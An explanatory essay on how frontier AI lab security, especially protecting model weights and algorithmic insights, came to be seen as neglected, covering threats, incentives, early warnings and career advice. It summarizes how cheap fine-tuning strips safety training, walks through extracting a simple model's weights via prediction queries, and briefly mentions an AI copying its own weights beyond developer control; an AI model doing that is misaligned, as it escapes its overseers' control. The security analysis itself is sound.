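# How the information security of frontier AI labs came to be recognized as a neglected priority

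## What a frontier lab has to protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. An outsider could steal and use both their trained models and their knowledge of how to make them. Information security means preventing unauthorized people from reading, copying or altering such information. Before 2020, only a few people thought that protecting AI labs required its own specialists. By 2026, the field had a common scale for levels of protection, written commitments from companies, laws, and public disputes over how badly the labs fell short.

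### Model weights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and their final values encode what it has learned. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that the file for a leading model runs to several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, called smuggling it out "non-trivial but possible".

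A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are expensive to produce, but a stolen copy is cheap to run. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of hundreds of millions for leading models. RAND put the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Besides computers, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and an expert might work that out from the weights themselves.

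Model weights differ from the customer records that people usually associate with data breaches. When customer records are stolen, the company can limit the damage by cancelling cards and resetting passwords. Stolen weights are a working product. Whoever has them can run the model, alter it and build on it, and nothing the developer later does to its own copy affects theirs.

A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and runs filters and monitoring on its own servers. A stolen copy runs without those filters and monitoring. It still has the trained refusals, but a little further training removes them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under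 $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses these results to argue against restricting weights, because customers can do much the same to closed models wherever a company sells fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's own service compromised a model for less than $0.20. The argument is fair as far as safety training goes, but a company can close a customer's account or repair its service, and it has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

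No one can take back a model once it has been copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. It notes that hosting websites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but that determined people keep or repost theirs. A spy agency would have no reason to post its copy, so the developer might not even know the model had been copied.

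Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they form a single object that hardly anyone needs to read. Customers need only the model's answers, and most staff need only for the model to run. RAND therefore judged weights easier to secure than a lab's other secrets. The lab can put the file behind interfaces that allow use but resist copying, and a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice than a stolen memo. Selling the model makes the weights harder to protect. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling weights in the memory of the chips that run them, points out that a company serving customers at scale has to run its model on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places.

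### Algorithmic insights

The other asset is the knowledge of how to build models, called algorithmic insights. Examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) include new model architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data at scale, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and tricks for running it more cheaply. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

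They are also much harder to lock up. An insight may fit in a few sentences, perhaps only one, as Toner told the Senate, and it may sit in an internal document, a chat message or the head of a researcher who may soon change jobs. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 remarked that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party conversation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough.

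The value of stolen weights or a stolen insight depends on the thief. Stolen weights let a thief run the model almost immediately, while a stolen insight helps a thief build models and can improve every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later language models far more usable. They would have needed chips, data and engineers to do it. A thief without these could do little with an insight except sell it.

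Stealing a model's weights does not necessarily mean stealing the lab's secrets about how it made the model, or vice versa. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about its development, though an attacker able to steal them has probably taken many of the secrets too.

The safety argument for guarding insights is less settled than the one for guarding weights. Many insights only make AI better or cheaper, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it open and highly contested whether society gains or loses when such insights spread.

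### The thieves

RAND ranks attackers in five classes by the resources behind an operation, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing their top priorities. Attackers' motives are too varied to fit on a single scale.

Criminals mostly want money, and they don't always need sophisticated tools. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, gave the example of Lapsus$ in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. This loose group of hackers, some apparently teenagers, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. It first got in by deceiving people, without using a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers know about and that has no fix. Suppliers are exposed too. Toner reported that in April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading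 American labs. It is less clear how a criminal would make money from weights. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more for them, but doubts the figure.

A competitor has the engineers and chips to exploit a stolen technique, and can sometimes learn a technique legally by hiring someone who knows it. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one, to copy some of that model's capability without taking its weights.

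Insiders, people with legitimate access to a lab's systems, are already past many of its defences. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study disagreed about a good deal, but they shared a concern about insiders. An insider may be working for somebody else. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs at American companies.

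States have the most money and patience. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Ladish thinks an advanced state can break into almost any target, but must choose its targets because each use of a zero-day risks exposing it. RAND is more pessimistic, because once a state has built its tools, one more attack costs far less than the price of developing them would suggest.

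The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, Ladish guessed that such a theft had probably already happened. The absence of public cases is weak evidence against that guess, since most state intrusions never become public.

Some writers now count the model itself among the threats. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI security*, for example, considers an AI system that copies its own weights to machines outside its developer's control.

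### What theft could lead to

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half of his working time protecting "that one file." He said the company worried much more about proliferation, the spread of a powerful technology to people who would misuse it, than about losing valuable property, which people assumed was its concern.

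The first of two harms that recur in the safety literature is that a hostile or reckless actor obtains a leading model. Such an actor could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, mass surveillance or weapons development. Ladish worries about carelessness as much as malice. Plans for handling very capable AI depend on the developer's caution, and people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be cautious. They would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push a company towards safe deployment.

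The other harm is that theft can make the robbed lab less cautious. A developer with a lead of a year or two over its rivals has time to stop and test a worrying model. Aschenbrenner argues that theft destroys this margin, and that with a lead of only one or two months, both sides race and drop safety checks first. Even before any theft, a developer that expects a rival to get a copy has less reason to hold a model back for further tests, since the delay may only give the rival time. This is a prediction with no recorded case to support it, and it holds only if the developer would otherwise use its lead to be cautious. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not have mattered much, and based his argument on later systems able to automate AI research.

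Sceptics of both worries make the good point that a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaks.

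The reply is much weaker for a model that a lab has withheld than for models already on sale. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours recounts, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risks, and gave a small number of partners early access to find and repair flaws in critical software. A thief with the weights could have used the months of delay to launch attacks. Banerjee also thinks unreleased models are the most valuable to steal, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

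### Why a lab might spend too little

People looking for the most useful problem to work on call a problem neglected when it gets far less skilled labour and money than its importance justifies. Neglect matters because of diminishing returns. The first few people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so, as Feng explains, extra resources achieve more where others have invested little. One part of a busy field can still be neglected. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* lists model confidentiality as neglected, but describes cyber evaluations and the protection of critical infrastructure as relatively well resourced.

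Low spending alone is weak evidence that more spending would achieve much. Oesterheld (2020) warns that it is easier to count the resources already invested than to estimate what more would achieve. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that if other actors are well informed, fairly rational and share one's values, they will already have taken the good opportunities. Frontier labs know their own systems better than any outsider, so anyone who believes they protect their weights too little should explain why they would pass up good opportunities to do more.

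The usual explanation is that the lab bears only part of the loss. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else another $9 billion, the measure is worth $500 million to society as a whole but only $50 million to the lab, so the lab declines it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) formally derives a similar result for companies that deploy AI agents, showing that when outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, the company's own calculation understates the cost to society.

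Gekker and colleagues apply the incentive argument to labs, and add that each layer of protection costs much more than the one before. They estimate that defence against the best-funded states would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to the labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. The estimates rest partly on the authors' word, although the incentive argument does not.

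Competition discourages labs from investing in security. Ladish guessed that top-level security might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and stressed that the guess was very rough. A lab that spent this much alone would fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that a 10 per cent slowdown may ruin a lab that accepts it alone, but be quite tolerable if every lab accepts it.

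Companies do, however, guard valuable things. For many AI providers the trained model is the entire product, as *CloakLM* notes, and a thief who served it to customers could wipe out the owner's advantage. Aschenbrenner, who is critical of the labs' security, points out that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation. Ladish agrees that labs have real incentives, and thinks these might lead them to protect themselves well enough to stop well-resourced criminals and, at some labs, lesser state operations. The dispute is about more capable state operations, whereas the trading firms show only that private companies can keep secrets from one another. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans China stole through less secure contractors even though the American government had strong reasons to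 protect them.

Banerjee's doubts about the market for stolen weights make the commercial motive for protecting them look even weaker. On this view, a foreign state would lack the chips to undercut a lab such as OpenAI and would earn nothing by selling access to the public. If so, the lab might lose few customers to the theft that matters most for national security, and a lab that cared only about revenue would have little reason to pay to prevent it.

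## Warnings before 2020 and a funder's failed search for a security expert

Since the labs had reasons to spend too little on security, much depended on outsiders noticing the problem, and before 2020 few did. Writers on AI risk mentioned espionage in passing, academics worked out how to copy a model through its public interface, and a handful of organizations argued about which results to publish. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds work on catastrophic risks, took a more practical approach and began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018. In June 2019, two of its staff explained why they had not found one.

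### Espionage in Bostrom's account of an AI race

In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote that governments might try to steal advanced AI. A powerful state that wanted a foreign project might use espionage, theft, kidnapping or bribery, and might destroy a project it could not acquire. Bostrom compared when rival powers acquired six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The second power acquired each one roughly one to sixty months after the first, in many cases with help from espionage and published information.

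In the book, Bostrom addresses security most directly when discussing a joint project between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The project's scientists might have to live cut off from the world, with a single vetted channel for messages. He thought the necessary security "might be nearly unattainable at present", but that better lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later this century.

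All this was about imagined future projects. In 2014, by Bostrom's account, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI work, so there was little reason to examine any particular company's security. In the closing chapter, he recommends strategic research, a network of donors, safety research and good practice among AI researchers, but not hiring security staff. He mentions secrecy only briefly, noting that a project must be able to avoid leaks, which may be hard for academics who are used to sharing everything.

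The book does contain a simple model that helps explain why theft could make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each decides how much effort to shift from speed to safety. A team's performance is its capability minus the effort it puts into safety, and the best performer wins. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has reason to take fewer than the others, until none takes any. If capabilities differ widely, the leader can take some precautions, because a rival that accepts slightly more risk is unlikely to overtake it.

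Bostrom used the model to argue for collaboration, but it also applies to theft. A stolen technique makes the teams more equal, which brings back the pressure to cut precautions. In the model, the race also becomes more dangerous on average when teams know how capable their rivals are, so even a spy who learned only how far a lab had got would do some harm. The model is very crude and leaves out laws, conscience and a team's fear of its own product.

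Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), first issued as a technical report in 2016, is about deliberate release, not theft. Bostrom argues that if developers promptly publish their code and ideas, the race tightens, because only computing power and data separate the competitors. The leader may then be unable to pause for safety work, or to accept a safety measure that slows the system down, without giving up the lead.

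This reasoning also applies to theft, except that stolen code helps only the thief, while published code helps every competitor. The paper also suggests that a project might benefit from openness early on, then become closed when the technology becomes dangerous. Bostrom saw that this switch might be difficult, because a culture of openness can become entrenched and some commitments are hard to reverse. If opening up later is easier than closing down later, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option.

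### Copying a model through its public interface

Academic work on "model stealing" is less related to lab security than its name suggests. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated attacks on BigML and Amazon, which let customers query trained models over the internet. The attacker sends ordinary queries and reconstructs the model from the answers, without breaking into any systems.

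For one common type of model this takes only school algebra. The model gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Here the x's are the customer's inputs, the w's and b are the learned numbers, and p is the confidence score the service returns. Taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) gives w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. With two inputs, the query (0, 0) gives b, (1, 0) gives w₁ + b, and (0, 1) gives w₂ + b.

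The same paper describes another attack for decision trees, which are models that sort each case through a series of questions. The attacker works out the questions by varying the inputs and watching for the answer to change. An obvious defence, returning only the final label without the confidence score, makes copying less efficient, but the attacker can still train a substitute on the labels.

The harms the paper names are lost revenue, leaks of private training data, and help for people trying to evade a model, such as spammers testing a filter. It does not mention catastrophic harm. Later research kept to the same problem, as shown by the bibliography of *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), which includes 2019 papers about copying image classifiers and detecting such attempts.

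Nobody can recover the weights of a modern chatbot by solving a few linear equations, but the cruder method of training a substitute on a model's answers is still used and is now called distillation. It needs only the answers a model gives its users, so guarding the weights does little to prevent it. The 2016 work was therefore an early warning about distillation and had almost nothing to do with the theft of weights that later worried the labs' security chiefs.

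### Misuse, and what to publish

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out the month Open Philanthropy began its search. It grew out of a 2017 workshop, and its authors came from fourteen institutions, including OpenAI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Most of it is about what criminals and governments might do with AI, such as automated hacking, personalized fraud and drone attacks.

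The paper discusses theft in a few places. It notes that someone who breaks into an AI system may steal its algorithms or the trained model, and it calls for cybersecurity to be a major and ongoing priority. It asks whether AI chips could include features that prevent copying, and it proposes sharing some sensitive results only with organizations that meet certain criteria, including effective information security.

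The report also raises espionage when it argues that restricting AI code is unlikely to fully prevent misuse on its own, partly because determined and well-funded actors can steal the code. It then turns to less capable attackers, whom secure systems, responsible disclosure and better-informed policymakers might still hold off. That focus was reasonable in a report about misuse, but it left out how to protect the labs themselves from theft.

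One of the report's ideas for limiting misuse was to let customers query a model held by a central provider without seeing its technical details. Commercial AI companies later worked largely this way. The attacks of 2016 exploited the same arrangement.

Meanwhile, researchers were debating how much to publish. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, argued for a compromise because complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed really bad. Two organizations soon moved towards secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on how to control very capable AI, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results internal by default. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it released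 only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and held back the full version until November.

These decisions were about what the organizations chose to publish. Withholding a result protects it only as long as nobody steals it, so an organization that starts to withhold its work takes on a security problem and needs someone in charge of it.

### The case for specialists

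In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser wanted people to train for that job. Both worked at Open Philanthropy on reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic. They published the post on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and noted that it was not their employer's official position.

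They predict that as AI improves, states and others will attack the leading projects with growing skill to steal their technology. They argue that unless highly skilled and experienced security teams stop these attacks, it becomes more likely that a malicious or careless thief will be the first to deploy world-changing AI, or that a tighter race will leave developers too little time for safety work.

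In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser add that the mere prospect of theft discourages safety checks, even at a project too far ahead to fear being overtaken by legitimate means. Bostrom's paper on openness had left out that a lead gives a project time for caution only if the project can keep that lead.

A person who joins a lab's security team makes a difference only if they do better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that someone who had spent years thinking about AI risk might do better because they understood the problem more fully. Such a person could also influence the wider project for the good, for example by pressing for work on accidents.

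They also saw uses for security experts in research. Some researchers believed that the habit of looking for ways a system can fail would help in designing safe AI. Others expected automated hacking to be one of the first ways AI changed the world, and wanted people who could study it. Some also hoped that cryptography would let rival projects prove facts about themselves, such as how they were using their computers, without revealing everything else.

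The other half of the case concerned biological attacks. People who study how to prevent them make notes on weaknesses in existing defences, and those notes would be useful to an attacker. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that some states were probably running biological weapons programmes, and that states were also the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks. Fear of leaks was already hampering the research that Open Philanthropy and its grantees could do, while the danger to AI labs was still mostly a forecast.

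The post does not assess how well any lab was protected in 2019. Its claim that theft would be dangerous rests on what it describes as a common view among people who had studied advanced AI for several years. Those people were few and read each other's drafts. Bostrom's paper on openness thanks Muehlhauser and the founders of DeepMind for comments. The post thanks staff at OpenAI, MIRI and Bostrom's institute, as well as Jeffrey Ladish, who later worked on security at Anthropic. Agreement within such a small, connected group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, but the acknowledgements show that people inside the labs had heard the argument by 2019.

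A commenter on a later forum post, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, disagreed. They argued that the effect of spying on a race is too complicated for any game-theoretic model to capture, and saw no support for making its prevention a priority. They also noted that a project with no secrets has no espionage to fear. The first point has some merit, since a theft could in principle help the more careful side catch up. It is a weaker objection to the worry about malicious thieves, because their having a powerful system would be bad whoever was winning. Having no secrets would not address that worry, since malicious actors could then get the technology without stealing it.

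### The search that began in February 2018

Open Philanthropy wanted one full-time security expert to work out which security measures were feasible for the organizations it funded and how much they would deter attackers, and to help put them in place. The expert would also help build a field of security specialists concerned with catastrophic risk. Sixteen months later the post was still empty. Zabel and Muehlhauser called the search "preliminary" and did not say how many people they had approached or what salary they had in mind.

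They attribute the failed search in large part to the job market. Senior security professionals, including candidates for the role, kept telling them that it was a seller's market, in which a talented expert could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often involved running large teams on big, interesting projects.

The job would also have carried less prestige in the security profession than a post at a large technology company, and would have done less for a later career. Its duties were too varied to match a familiar title, such as security analyst or chief information security officer, and this could deter candidates who disliked risk. A co-author added in the comments that most security officers protect a single organization, while this one would have served Open Philanthropy and several grantees, all with different needs.

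Zabel and Muehlhauser also knew little about the security field, which made it hard to attract good candidates and to recognize them. They were wary because whoever they hired would probably see sensitive information and learn exactly where the organizations were vulnerable. A poor choice would have been worse for Open Philanthropy than for an employer hiring only for itself, because grantees may feel unable to refuse help from someone their funder has sent, even if they have misgivings.

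A reader also spotted a small obstacle. People interested in security careers were to register through an online form that required a Google account, and the reader thought this would drive away the privacy-minded experts the form was meant to find.

### Why they wanted people who already cared

Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded that the best candidates might be people who were already worried about catastrophic risk and could learn security. They expected such people to mind the drawbacks less. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to take an obscure job with an awkward description, even if another job pays more.

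They also expected these people to do the job differently. An ordinary security officer mostly deals with criminals and common intrusions, whereas someone worried about global catastrophe might focus on states. In biology, such a person might give more attention to academics and think tanks. They also hoped these people would be familiar with explicit forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates, partly because colleagues at these organizations used them. A few trusted experts would make later hiring easier, since they could judge other candidates.

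The search had given them some evidence for this preference. In a reply to a reader, one author said it had been difficult to find experienced experts who could readily adapt standard security thinking to Open Philanthropy's unusual threats. This evidence is hard to weigh, because the people judging the experts admitted that they were poorly placed to do so. A candidate who seemed inflexible to them may have had good professional reasons to doubt the threats they described.

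Another commenter, who had some security training and had once tried to hire a security officer, suggested persuading established security experts to care about catastrophic risk. The commenter suspected that people who chose security as a career would find it much harder to become good at it than people who chose machine learning. Persuading existing experts would have saved years of training, but the commenter knew many people in security who thought that effective altruists were wrong about these risks, so persuading them might also have been slow.

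### How many people were needed

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated in the post that work focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI, had demand in 2019 for about 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 people by 2029. They called demand for more than 75 at least "plausible" if the leading AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

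Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast is imprecise. A rise to just over 25 roles would be an eightfold increase from 3 but less than a doubling from 15, and "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. It is also debatable which roles count. The forecast covers only jobs focused on reducing catastrophic risk, so a lab could employ a hundred security engineers to protect its revenue without adding to the total. Comparing the forecast with the labs' actual hiring, as a later section does, requires first deciding which jobs fit its wording.

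There was also the opposite doubt about the estimate. When a reader asked why, as they had heard, some people advised against this career, one author recalled that the main worry had been how few important jobs of this type there might be over the next couple of decades. The author accepted that there would probably be fewer than in AI policy, but argued that few people were focused on catastrophic risk and few of those would suit security work. Even if many of the suitable people switched, there might still be more jobs than people to fill them.

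Zabel and Muehlhauser admitted that the choice carried some risk for an individual, and recommended it only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. A trained security expert who never found one would still have a well-paid and interesting profession. They tentatively suggested learning on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps in a government agency. A commenter with security experience doubted that junior government posts offered enough freedom or mentoring, and stressed the value of responding to real attacks and learning to carry them out.

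### Could they not have hired consultants?

The most useful exchange in the comments started with a reader who had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it hard, but no harder than hiring usually is. The reader thought someone who wanted advice on encrypting servers rented from Amazon could probably find it, perhaps for more than $200 an hour. The reader supposed that Open Philanthropy must want something much rarer, such as new cryptographic methods or people able to turn theories of international relations into security protocols.

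One author answered that the role was closer to a "security officer", who would think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including targeted attacks by a state, and develop partly custom systems to meet them. The officer would then have to learn from staff how much inconvenience they could tolerate, adjust the systems accordingly, and perhaps train people to use them. The officer could outsource tasks such as configuring rented servers. New cryptography might occasionally be useful but was not the main need. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they had not yet met its needs.

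The reply concedes that ordinary security skill was for sale at a price a large grant-maker could easily pay. But Open Philanthropy could not buy judgement about which threats mattered and how much disruption was worth accepting to meet them. Consultants normally rely on the client to settle these questions, and Open Philanthropy did not know enough to do so. The reader's account and the reply can therefore both be right.

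It is less clear that the role required unusual intelligence. When asked how demanding the work was, one author said the requirement was closer to not having struggled with mathematics at school than to exceptional ability. If that is right, candidates were scarce because few people had both experience and an interest in unusual threats, a combination that ordinary capable people could acquire in time.

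### A shortage of people, or an unattractive job?

A vacancy can stay open for sixteen months because there are few suitable people or because they prefer to work elsewhere. Training could address a shortage, but if the job is unattractive, the employer could redesign it or pay more. Zabel and Muehlhauser give reasons of both kinds without ranking them, and they don't state the salary, so an outsider cannot tell whether higher pay would have filled the post.

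Some of the post's evidence counts against a pure shortage of experts. There were candidates, since the post quotes what they said about the market. A seller's market with seven-figure salaries means that experts exist but other employers are paying for them. It is also unclear from the post whether the candidates turned down Open Philanthropy or Open Philanthropy turned them down.

The explanations also compound, so requirements that are not extreme individually can together leave very few candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have the necessary experience, one in 50 of them can adapt to these unusual threats, and one in 20 of those would accept the job. That leaves ten people in the world. If an employer with little knowledge of the field can identify and trust only one in ten of them, one remains, and a preliminary search could easily miss that person. Paying enough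 to double the share who would accept would double the final number, as would doubling the share the employer could recognize.

This helps explain the preference for people who were already motivated. Concern about catastrophic risk plausibly raises both the share who can adapt and the share who would accept, while money raises only the latter. But hardly any of these people had the experience, which takes years to get. Changing the job might have worked faster. For instance, Open Philanthropy could have divided the duties between an ordinary security officer and one of its own staff who understood the risks. The post does not discuss this option, though its remark about outsourcing comes close.

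The search is weaker evidence about the labs than about small non-profits, which shared Open Philanthropy's disadvantages and often had less money. A lab needs someone to defend one organization, can offer a large engineering project and a recognized title, and pays like a technology company, so most of the reasons an expert might refuse a grant-maker do not apply to it. If a lab lacked security staff in 2019, the likelier explanation is that it had not tried hard to hire them or had spent its money on something else.

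The failed search does show that this part of the problem lacked people more than money. The funder wanted to pay for the work but had found nobody to do it, so more donations alone would have achieved little. Zabel and Muehlhauser put their effort into recruiting instead, and at least one reader responded at once, commenting on the post that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, due to start the following Tuesday.

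## Career advice that steered people towards AI security, 2019 to 2023

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, did the most to spread Zabel and Muehlhauser's post. It publishes interviews, career reviews and a short list of "priority paths", the careers it considers most valuable. It added information security to that list in April 2023, almost four years after the post.

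### From a forum post to a tentative suggestion

The post first led to an October 2019 podcast in which Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read writer on computer security. *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) lists the post as the episode's "motivating article", and Wiblin told Schneier that the post had prompted the invitation.

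Schneier approved of the career but disagreed with the argument for it. He thought security was a great way to improve the world because everything else people do with computers depends on it. He was less worried about advanced AI than about insecure phones and cars, and expected solutions to today's problems to apply to later ones. He also dismissed the worry about leaks of notes on possible biological attacks. He said that dangerous ideas are easy to come by and that hiding one would probably delay an attacker by two or three weeks.

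Schneier expected companies to keep their AI algorithms as trade secrets, as Google does with its search ranking, but he did not expect the secrets to last. He thought a company would stay safe by moving fast enough that whatever leaked was soon out of date. That may be good advice for a company that only wants to stay ahead of its competitors. It does not help a developer that wants to use its lead to stop and test a worrying model, because anyone who stole its work could catch up during the pause.

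In June 2020, 80,000 Hours published a list of careers that looked promising but were not priority paths. It had asked six advisers which careers more people should explore, then briefly looked into each suggestion. The website version, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), lists information security among the options that might be as good as the priority paths for many people, though the staff had not investigated them enough to be sure.

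The entry cited two sources, the 2019 post and the Schneier interview. The post had prompted the interview, and the entry acknowledged that Schneier disputed the post's claims about AI and biology. So the case for these careers still depended on the argument of two people at one funder. 80,000 Hours was open about this, and explained that it had not made security a priority path because it had spent too little time on how people succeed in the field.

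The entry described two routes into AI security. Readers could aim for a security job at a leading AI lab, preparing much as they would for AI safety research, or they could first build a career in government or at a large technology company and move to an important project later. The staff had heard that some large companies let engineers retrain in security. The staff suggested studying computer science and statistics, and thought that examining real systems or entering hacking competitions might be a better start than a certificate.

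### The argument from inside Anthropic

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance and hardware, published a sequel to the 2019 post on the same forum. They argued that safely developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, would take a security effort well beyond what technology companies normally make.

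Part of their reason was that the systems were complex, which gave them a large "attack surface", the security term for all the points where someone could try to break in. The paper describing OpenAI's GPT-3 had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. Their work ran on rented servers and on software from many outside suppliers, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in these parts or trick one member of staff.

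The other reason was the skill of the likely attackers. Ladish and Heim expected states to want AI for its military and commercial value, and because they might come to see AGI as a strategic technology, like nuclear weapons. They stressed that whether a state attacked a lab would depend more on how decisive it believed the lab's work to be than on how decisive the work actually was.

Much of the post elaborated the 2019 argument, but Ladish and Heim widened the list of targets. They argued that chip and software suppliers needed protection as well as labs, and so did AI governance researchers, who might know about systems still in development. The post also gave recent examples of attacks, from the sophisticated to the simple. Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers took over prominent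 Twitter accounts by manipulating a few employees.

They advised starting early, because security is hard to add to a finished system. They recommended up-to-date devices, encryption and strong login checks as cheap first steps, and said staff training and background checks would have to follow. They planned to explain how to train for the work in a second post, although Ladish mentioned that Anthropic was hiring.

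At the end of March 2022, Wiblin interviewed Nova DasSarma, who was responsible for Anthropic's computer systems and their security. She recommended limiting who could access a model's weights, raising an alarm at unusual access patterns, and moving unused copies to encrypted storage that takes hours to open.

DasSarma thought people learned this work mainly by doing it. A beginner could experiment with the free credit that cloud companies offer, often about $200, then build and release a small public service and deal with whatever its users did to it. She thought machine learning knowledge mattered less, because a strong software engineer could pick it up. She also warned against treating security as a set of compliance rules, because attackers don't care whether a company has followed them.

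### A career review, then a place on the priority list

The first thorough guide, *Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2023), came out in January 2023. Bloomfield wrote it for 80,000 Hours with help from Ladish. It opens with the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Podesta was suspicious of a message asking for a new password, but an aide replied that it was "legitimate", and later said this was a typo for "illegitimate". Bloomfield used the case to show how much can depend on one organization's security staff.

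The review's argument for security work is broader than the earlier ones because it covers charities that deal with hostile governments and foundations that move large sums of money, as well as AI labs and biologists. Bloomfield warned that the work achieves little where an employer wants security only to satisfy regulators or customers. According to the review, many specialists come to realize that they are barely making their organization safer.

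The main new element was a complete route into the field for people with no experience. Bloomfield suggested that they first try a free online course to see whether they liked the subject. The usual next step is a computing degree, ideally with a part-time IT job and at least one machine learning course, but people can also start on a help desk or in a junior software job and move across. Certificates help some applicants get a first job but are not required.

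Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years somewhere that already did security well, such as a technology company, a bank or a specialist agency, because small charities can rarely train beginners. The review favoured defensive jobs over paid hacking, or "penetration testing". Defenders learn about more parts of an organization and can choose whom they protect, while testers mostly work for whichever clients their firm takes on. People should look for the employer whose work matters most only after this training.

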